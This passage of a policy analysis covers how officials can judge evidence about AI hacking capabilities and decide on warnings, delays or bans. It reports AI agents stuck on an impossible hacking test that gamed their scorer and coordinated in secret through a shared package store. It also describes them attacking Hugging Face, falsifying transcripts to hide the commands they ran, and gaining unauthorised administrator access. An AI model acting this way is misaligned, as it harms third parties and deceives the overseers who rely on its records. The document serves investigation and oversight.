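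Anthropic's public reply did not resolve these complaints. The day after publication, it corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It also said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The authorities, unlike the public, could in principle compare Anthropic's account with the victims' logs.

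Anthropic's report is decent evidence that somebody used Claude in a serious hacking campaign, partly because the company admitted things that made both its product and the attack look less impressive. The report is weak evidence that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. To check that figure, an official could ask Anthropic for all the sessions aimed at one victim, match the commands to the victim's logs, and mark every point at which a person changed what the model did.

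### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders got much more evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

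Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and let them speak with nine of its researchers.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw they required could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found each other through a shared store of software packages, and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

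They attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

The transcripts showed, far more clearly than Hugging Face's logs could have, that no person told the agents to attack the company, although other agents gave them assignments. Investigators could also use the records to estimate how common the behaviour was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack took off, over 90% joined in. The overall percentage therefore greatly understates how likely an agent on the board at that point was to take part.

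The investigators could not assume the raw records were accurate, because some agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, often because the agents' computing environments had been reset. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also matched the victim's records, showing the agents losing access at the time on 13 July when Hugging Face said it had cut off the attackers.

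The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search OpenAI had designed around signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they finally got a broader set of 1,196, which came from a simple search for use of the message board. The new material led them to expand and revise their report considerably. An official who accepts a developer's first selection of records could therefore get a misleading picture even if the developer is acting in good faith.

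No person could read everything in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case Sol described another agent's malicious code change without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators saw no deliberate lying but were not confident they would have caught it. It would have been useful to have a different developer's model read the transcripts too, though OpenAI might have refused to share them with it.

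The terms of access caused the investigation's most serious gaps. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, but the investigators could not run it, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it would attack again. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples.

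OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards, and whether the company's safeguards and repairs were adequate. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's own report found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's report and had not seen it before publication.

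OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the cuts did not affect their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected their concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again.

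*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized the company's own report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and for Congress or the states to require this if companies would not agree. A public body of that kind would help most in establishing what OpenAI knew before July, because a company is unlikely to invite outsiders to investigate that.

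### ARTEX and the meaning of large numbers

ARTEX is free software that connects AI models to hacking tools so that agents can test a network's security. It has no model of its own. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals began using it, but copies still circulate. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX against companies around the world since at least August.

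The case that attackers used ARTEX is strong because several security firms reached that conclusion from different records. CrowdStrike found an ARTEX installation on a server used in attacks on South Korean banks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker left folders containing ARTEX settings and AI session histories open to the internet. Such mistakes are common enough that Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs left behind by people using AI coding tools.

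Check Point, another security firm, found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their whole databases. The databases recorded what the operators asked for and what the agents did, evidence that victims usually lack. In one cryptocurrency campaign, operators set 292 objectives and then gave no more instructions, and the agents produced 400,791 messages. The campaign earned nothing, partly because agents mistook ordinary server responses for successful thefts, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in another operation, agents stole more than 300 certificates used to approve iPhone apps, three of which passed the researchers' validation checks.

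These databases show agents working for long periods without supervision, which makes it more plausible that Claude did most of the work in the 2025 campaign. But ten careless operators may not be typical, since people who secure their databases might also supervise their agents more closely.

Microsoft had another kind of evidence, the sign-in records of its own cloud service. It attributed an October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX. Huntress, a security firm, separately saw unauthorised sign-ins to the same customers' accounts, which confirms the attack but not the use of ARTEX. Huntress thought the pattern of sign-ins indicated "a script working from a target list", according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*,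 but either a person or an agent could write and run such a script.

The FBI's alert provides less independent evidence than its authority suggests. Its count of exposed installations comes from researchers, and Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) attributes to Microsoft the alert's statement that some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. An official who treated the FBI, Check Point and Microsoft as three separate sources for these facts would be counting some of the evidence twice.

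Many of the figures in the coverage do not count successful attacks.

| Figure | What it counts | Successful attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 | Systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel at some point (Check Point) | No |
| 1,608 | Those still live and publicly accessible (Check Point) | No |
| 1,465 | Exposed consoles found by Censys, a company that scans the internet; about 815 look distinct | No |
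| More than 151,000 | Failed logins to 327 accounts at eight organisations (Microsoft) | No, every one failed |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants, or customers' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud, where the attackers tried to sign in (Microsoft) | Not necessarily |
| Almost 1,000 | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attacker's address (Huntress) | Only some |
| More than 300 | Tenants among those where a sign-in succeeded (Huntress) | Yes, but not proof of stolen data |
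| About 67,000 | People whose data attackers took from South Korean financial firms (FBI) | Yes |

Censys counted 815 exposed systems with the ARTEX tool after excluding about 650 identically configured machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). A Censys researcher acknowledged in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* that some of the 815 may belong to legitimate testers.

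Some outlets made the figure of 2,250 tenants sound more alarming when they repeated it. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to the tenants, and notes that another outlet changed this to "reach". Infosecurity Magazine (2026), summarising the FBI's alert, wrote that the attack "enabled access" to them, while Soha described the same number as sign-in attempts. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed and did not say how many customers the group had compromised.

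Microsoft's summary also mentioned the 2,250 tenants alongside a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. That rate matches the peak of the password guessing against the eight organisations, in which every attempt failed. The stolen ConnectWise credentials were used for more than 200 sign-ins in just under four minutes, or roughly 50 a minute.

ConnectWise could not supply the missing total because it cannot see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), so each customer would have to check its own records. The South Korean total is easier to trace. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected people, Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000 and Kookmin Bank 119, which together account for nearly all of the FBI's 67,000. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026)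 also reported that at least nine banks had been targets, though some of them may have lost nothing.

It is less clear which AI models did the hacking. The South Korean attacker reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but that tool can run other companies' models, and some sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. DeepSeek's model did most of the work inside ARTEX. On one of the installations Check Point examined, the operator switched to Chinese models after Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused requests. A developer's logs may therefore cover only part of an attack, and if the attacker runs a downloaded model, no developer has logs.

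### The records a developer must keep

In each of these cases, what outsiders could establish depended on what somebody had kept. A developer should preserve the following:

- An encrypted copy of the exact model, along with its harness, instructions, settings and safeguards. Keeping the copy is of limited use unless independent investigators can later run it in a sealed environment.
- Complete transcripts, including the raw reasoning and every command and result. Each action needs its own timestamp. OpenAI's transcripts lacked these, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times before they could put events in order.
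- Failed and abandoned runs, without which nobody can calculate how often a model attacks or succeeds.
- Network and login records, stored where the agents cannot reach them. If an agent has falsified its transcript, these may show what it actually did.
- Monitoring alerts, with a record of who saw each one and what they did about it, and the staff messages about it. These show when the company knew.
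- Relevant training data and earlier test results, so that investigators can find out when the behaviour began.
- For misuse by customers, the account details and prompts, and the results that the customer's tools sent back to the model.

The developer should also log every deletion and reset, and could send a regulator a hash of each day's records to show later that nobody had changed them. The hash would not show whether an agent had falsified a transcript before the developer stored it, which is another reason to keep separate network records.

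Developers need to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover an incident. If OpenAI had kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, as Anthropic does with the data of Fable's customers, the record of the Medicare access would have disappeared on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI found it. Under the EU's code, developers should keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't help if they delete the raw logs before anyone recognises the incident. Keeping conversations for longer reduces customers' privacy, but this concern is much weaker for a developer's own test and training runs, where the Hugging Face attack began.

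Storing data is also cheaper than searching it. OpenAI has said it is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. Storing that much data would cost about $1 million a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping an attack. According to Soha, the FBI advises victims to save their logs before they revoke an intruder's access, but not to let this delay urgent containment. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by automatically copying its logs to a separate system as the agents work, so that nobody has to save the evidence before shutting the agents down.

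## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Tests, logs and outside reports rarely settle a claim completely, so officials have to decide how sure to be before acting. That depends on the action, since a ban, unlike a warning, takes a useful product away from people doing honest work with it. In June 2026 American officials asked OpenAI to delay a model they were still testing. In December British officials responded to an alarming test result by advising defenders.

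### Four ways to respond

The mildest response is to warn the people who would have to defend against an attack. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists what the British government recommended in April, after AISI tested Mythos Preview. The government asked company boards to follow its code on managing cyber risk, and companies to use a free early-warning service and Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections. It recommended the same steps against ordinary hackers, so a company that followed them would have benefited even if the claims about Mythos had been hype. But managers who have sat through several false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next warning.

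Closer testing costs staff time and a little computing. It is worth doing whenever a possible result would change what officials do next.

A delayed or limited release gives testers time to finish and the makers of important software a head start on repairs. It also makes customers wait and reduces the developer's sales, so it should last only as long as the testing or repairs require.

A ban on access, such as the Fable 5 order, needs the strongest evidence. Before imposing one, officials should also have a baseline comparison showing that attackers can't just switch to another model. Officials can combine these responses. For example, they could warn banks on the first day, ask for a two-week delay on the third day, and decide about a ban when the test results arrive.

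### From 10% to 90%

Suppose officials think a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and they have a test that confirms 90% of true claims and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. These numbers are illustrative, since no agency has published such error rates for a real hacking test. Imagining 1,000 such claims is the easiest way to see what a result means.

| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
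|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass one test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Pass two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Fail the first test | 10 | 810 | 1% |

Suppose one in ten claims is true and a test is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Out of 100 claims, 9 of the 10 true ones would pass the test, and so would 9 of the 90 false ones. A claim that passes one test therefore has a 50% chance of being true.

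The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. A successful test is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 1 to 1. A second independent success multiplies them by nine again, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.

The effect of a test result depends heavily on the starting probability. One successful test would raise a probability of 30% to 79%, but would raise a probability of 1% to only 8%. Experts can get the starting figure badly wrong. When the Astra models solved Zero Energy, contrary to AISI's forecast, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted by Engadget. Officials should therefore try several starting figures and see whether their decision changes.

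### Two tests that share a flaw

The second test raises the probability to 90% only if an error in the first does not make the same error in the second more likely. If the second test used a copy of Zero Energy, for example, a model that succeeded in the first only because of the router error would succeed again.

Suppose 45 of the 90 false claims that passed the first test did so because of a flaw that the second test shares. All 45 will pass again, and two or three of the others will pass by chance. That leaves about 47 false claims alongside the 81 true ones, so a claim that passes both tests has a 63% chance of being true, not 90%. If the second test made exactly the same errors as the first, the probability would stay at 50% however many times the testers repeated it. A second test is therefore worth more if a different team builds a different network and uses its own harness.

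Tests that differ in this way can also produce conflicting results. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own exercises and concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened network. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's result is evidence that Astra can break into well-protected companies without help, while Irregular's is evidence against it.

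A failure is usually weaker evidence than a success, so the two should not simply cancel out. Suppose Irregular's targets were so difficult that 50% of models with the claimed ability would fail, as would 90% of models without it. A failure would then lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 36%, still well above the original 10%.

### How likely is likely enough

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. *A* is the cost of acting on a false claim. *L* is the net loss from not acting on a true one, which is the harm the action would have prevented minus what the action itself costs. The expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which is when

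*p* > *A* / (*A* + *L*)

The table applies this to invented costs, in arbitrary units.

| Response | *A* | *L* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to defenders | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Two-week delay | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Ban on access | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The same ban, when attackers can switch to other models | 20 | 5 | 80% |

Before any test, when the claim has a 10% chance of being true, officials should issue the warning but not delay or ban the model. If one successful test raises that chance to 50%, it also passes the threshold for a ban, provided attackers have no good substitute for the model.

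The last row shows how much a substitute matters. The ban causes a loss of 20 units whether or not the claim is true, so if it would prevent 50 units of harm, the net loss from not imposing it is 30. If attackers could do half of that harm with other models, the ban would prevent only 25 units, and the net loss would be 5. If they could do more than 60% of it, no test result would justify the ban.

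The formula compares each response with doing nothing, so officials should recalculate after each step. For example, companies that followed the warning have less to lose, so a later ban would bring less benefit.

Real values of *L* are very uncertain. According to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year. If a model raised that by 1% for six months, the extra damage would be about $100 million. A single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $260 million in direct losses, so 1% could easily be too low. A 10% increase over the same period would cost $1 billion. If a needless ban would cost $500 million and *L* is the extra damage, the threshold is 83% with the lower estimate and 33% with the higher one. Two officials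 who agree about what a test showed could therefore still disagree about the ban because they estimate *L* differently.

### When to wait for another test

Even after a claim passes the threshold, officials may do better to test it again before acting. At 50%, an immediate ban has an even chance of wasting 20 units, for an expected loss of 10. If officials instead run a second independent test and ban the model only if the test succeeds, they have a 5% chance of banning it needlessly and a 5% chance of wrongly leaving it available. The expected loss falls to 2.5 units (1 from the first mistake and 1.5 from the second), plus whatever harm the model does while they wait. Waiting is better unless the model, if the claim is true, would cause more than about 17 of the 30 units of loss before the test ends.

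For the warning, officials can justify only a much shorter delay. Issuing it when the claim has a 10% chance of being true has an expected loss of 0.9 units, and waiting for the first test lowers that only to about 0.6. Waiting is therefore worse if a real danger would cause more than about 3 of its 50 units of loss in the meantime. Officials should usually issue a warning before testing, but test before imposing a ban.

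This changes if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because a ban imposed after the second test would come too late to prevent most of the harm. A short hold on publication is better than a permanent ban or doing nothing, because it keeps both choices open. The government must be able to enforce the hold, however, which may not be possible if the developer is abroad.

Officials should also be careful with the phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used in August about Astra's possible Critical rating. Such a finding is a sensible reason to run more tests and tighten security, but it would be far too weak a standard for a ban, because testers can almost never rule out that a better harness or a larger budget would reveal more ability.

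### The argument over precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration on the environment, which governments adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. People who want governments to act early on AI make a similar argument, and most of their evidence is about speed.

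According to techUK, AISI found that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, up from every eight months earlier. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* puts AISI's estimate of the doubling time for autonomous hacking at roughly five months, measured by the length of task that models can reliably complete. At those rates, the best models could handle tasks 1.5 to 1.7 times as long by the end of a three-month investigation. After Zero Energy, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post. This doesn't show that the trend will continue, but officials would need a reason to assume a slowdown.

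The Australian Signals Directorate argues that defenders can no longer safely assume attackers will be many months behind the best models. It pointed out, as reported in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. (The rediscovery tests gave those models a good deal of help, so this is weaker support than it sounds.)

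*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues more generally that if governments demand strong evidence before they regulate anything, they will neglect risks that nobody has studied, and that early rules should make companies produce the evidence. This is a good argument for compulsory testing and record-keeping, which impose little burden if the danger proves small, but it supports a ban much less directly.

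The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle cannot guide decisions because regulation creates risks too. Restricting models that can hack is an unusually clear example, since defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told Expert Insights that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the ability of frontier models to find flaws "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security", according to The Record. A ban based on a false alarm would leave some of those flaws unfixed.

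Favouritism is the other main objection. Protect Democracy fears that officials will use control over releases to reward friendly companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has objected to the government choosing his customers. Critics can also ask whether the rules apply to everyone. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, said it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails, according to Hindustan Times. If only American developers face a delay, it may hurt American customers badly while barely hindering attackers.

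Rapid progress makes a slow investigation more dangerous, but it also means that a ban delays attackers for less time before they can get the ability elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cited AISI reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, and he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. The gap could turn out to be longer. AISI cautioned in its trends report that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

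The arguments for acting early outweigh those against it for warnings, testing and short delays, but not for bans, unless a release is irreversible and the government can stop it. The two agencies that most strongly stress the speed of AI progress, one British and one Australian, have mainly used this point to urge companies to improve their defences.

### Britain's advice after Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its results for the Astra models, Haigh set out the government's advice in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into an unspecified share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the agency commonly sees. This claim is much weaker than saying the models can break into any company, and Zero Energy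 supports it reasonably well because many real networks are easier targets than the range.

Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to:

- disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and keep a record of who owns the rest;
- repair known flaws within hours, not days;
- watch continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and restore systems;
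- replace old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline;
- use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that nothing in the advice was new except the urgency. This counts in the advice's favour, because the steps also stop human attackers and would still be useful if AISI had overestimated the models.

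Some of the steps are much more disruptive than others, though. An organisation can start using passkeys fairly easily, but taking an old system offline may stop part of a factory or hospital from working. A company that installs a software fix within hours also has less time to check that it doesn't break anything. The 2% threshold is reasonable for the easy steps but too low for the disruptive ones. Organisations should probably begin the disruptive steps with systems that attackers can reach from the internet, where the case for them does not depend on AI.

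The timing is harder to judge. AISI reportedly finished its runs on 13 November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when the results came out, and that the prime minister received them before the public did. By the formula, the NCSC could have issued the least burdensome advice on the day the model was released. But AISI needed time to read the transcripts and look for faults such as the router error. The wait probably did little damage, because OpenAI said it had released the model with stronger safeguards than the version AISI tested, and the NCSC had been telling organisations since the spring to prepare for faster and more frequent repairs.

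The same evidence would not have justified a ban in Britain, even if the law had allowed one, because AISI had tested the models with their safeguards off. Officials would have needed a successful attack on the public version's safeguards, followed by a test of how much hacking ability the attack unlocked.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which was Sol, but did not release them to the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

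Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said the approval process involved Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The administration approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

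OpenAI's own tests gave officials mixed evidence. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its Critical level, but also called it a "step change" in capability. It said one reason for releasing the model in stages was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

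The 13-day delay was a defensible response to that evidence. It was less disruptive than a ban, and CAISI used the time to test. OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. This complaint was accurate, but it also served OpenAI's commercial interests. The greater weakness was that the delay had no announced end date. OpenAI said only that it expected a broad release "in the coming weeks", and it is unclear from the public accounts which result would have prolonged or ended the delay.

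The choice of customers is much harder to defend. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

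A hacking test can show that a model needs a limited release, but not why one bank should get it before another. Officials could reasonably give priority to some companies, such as those that maintain widely used software, but they would need to publish their criteria so that a company left off the list could check whether it qualified. Quartz reported that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing whether the government would take a stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit when it approved OpenAI's models and perhaps when it delayed a rival's.

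Later evidence supports neither side completely. Sol never solved Zero Energy, which suggests that it was well short of the Astra models. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Delaying the public release longer would not have prevented that, because a delay would not have limited OpenAI's own use of the model.

### A fair procedure for a fast decision

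The people who test a claim should not decide how to respond to it. Testers can estimate how likely the claim is to be true, while ministers have to weigh the costs of acting and of waiting. In the GPT-5.6 case, CAISI tested the model and more senior officials handled the approval, but one of them was Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Testers who know what their boss wants may interpret an unclear result to fit. One remedy is for testers to sign their findings and send them to an outside reviewer before any minister sees them.

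Officials should also put their reasons in writing before a restriction takes effect. A page or two is enough to state:

- the exact claim, and the evidence for and against it;
- how likely officials think it is, and how much the tests changed their estimate;
- the expected costs of acting and of waiting;
- why a cheaper response would not be enough;
- which result would make them lift the restriction.

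Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 gave no such explanation, so Anthropic had to guess what it needed to fix. In an emergency, officials could explain briefly the same day and in full within a week.

Every restriction should have an expiry date, because otherwise officials can leave a weak decision in place by doing nothing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days on an existing range, so a 14-day delay would often be enough to run a test, read the records and make a decision. Officials could renew the delay only if they had new evidence or could explain why the test was unfinished. A ban could expire after 60 days, or sooner if a freely available model passed the same test, because attackers would then have a substitute.

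Appeals need to be fast, since a company that wins after six months may already have lost its customers. A small panel outside the deciding agency could hear a case within days and order a second team to repeat the test. When the evidence is secret, security-cleared lawyers can challenge it on the company's behalf, as special advocates do in some British cases. Customers who use the model for defence should be able to appeal too, because the developer may settle with the government on terms that don't help them. The restriction could stay in force during an appeal if lifting it would cause irreversible harm, such as publication of the model's weights.

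The agency can publish a lot without helping attackers, including the test conditions, the results for older models and any known faults in the test. It should withhold working exploits, unpatched flaws, the wording of effective jailbreaks and the solution to any range it wants to reuse. For Zero Energy, Help Net Security's summary of AISI's report mentions that the models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. That much detail helps defenders understand what kind of attacker they face without giving anyone a method to copy.

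If the agency has to withhold details, it can publish a hash of the full report and set a date for reviewing whether to release more. It should immediately publish its rules for choosing early customers, because those rules contain no attack methods. The US government has not published its own rules.
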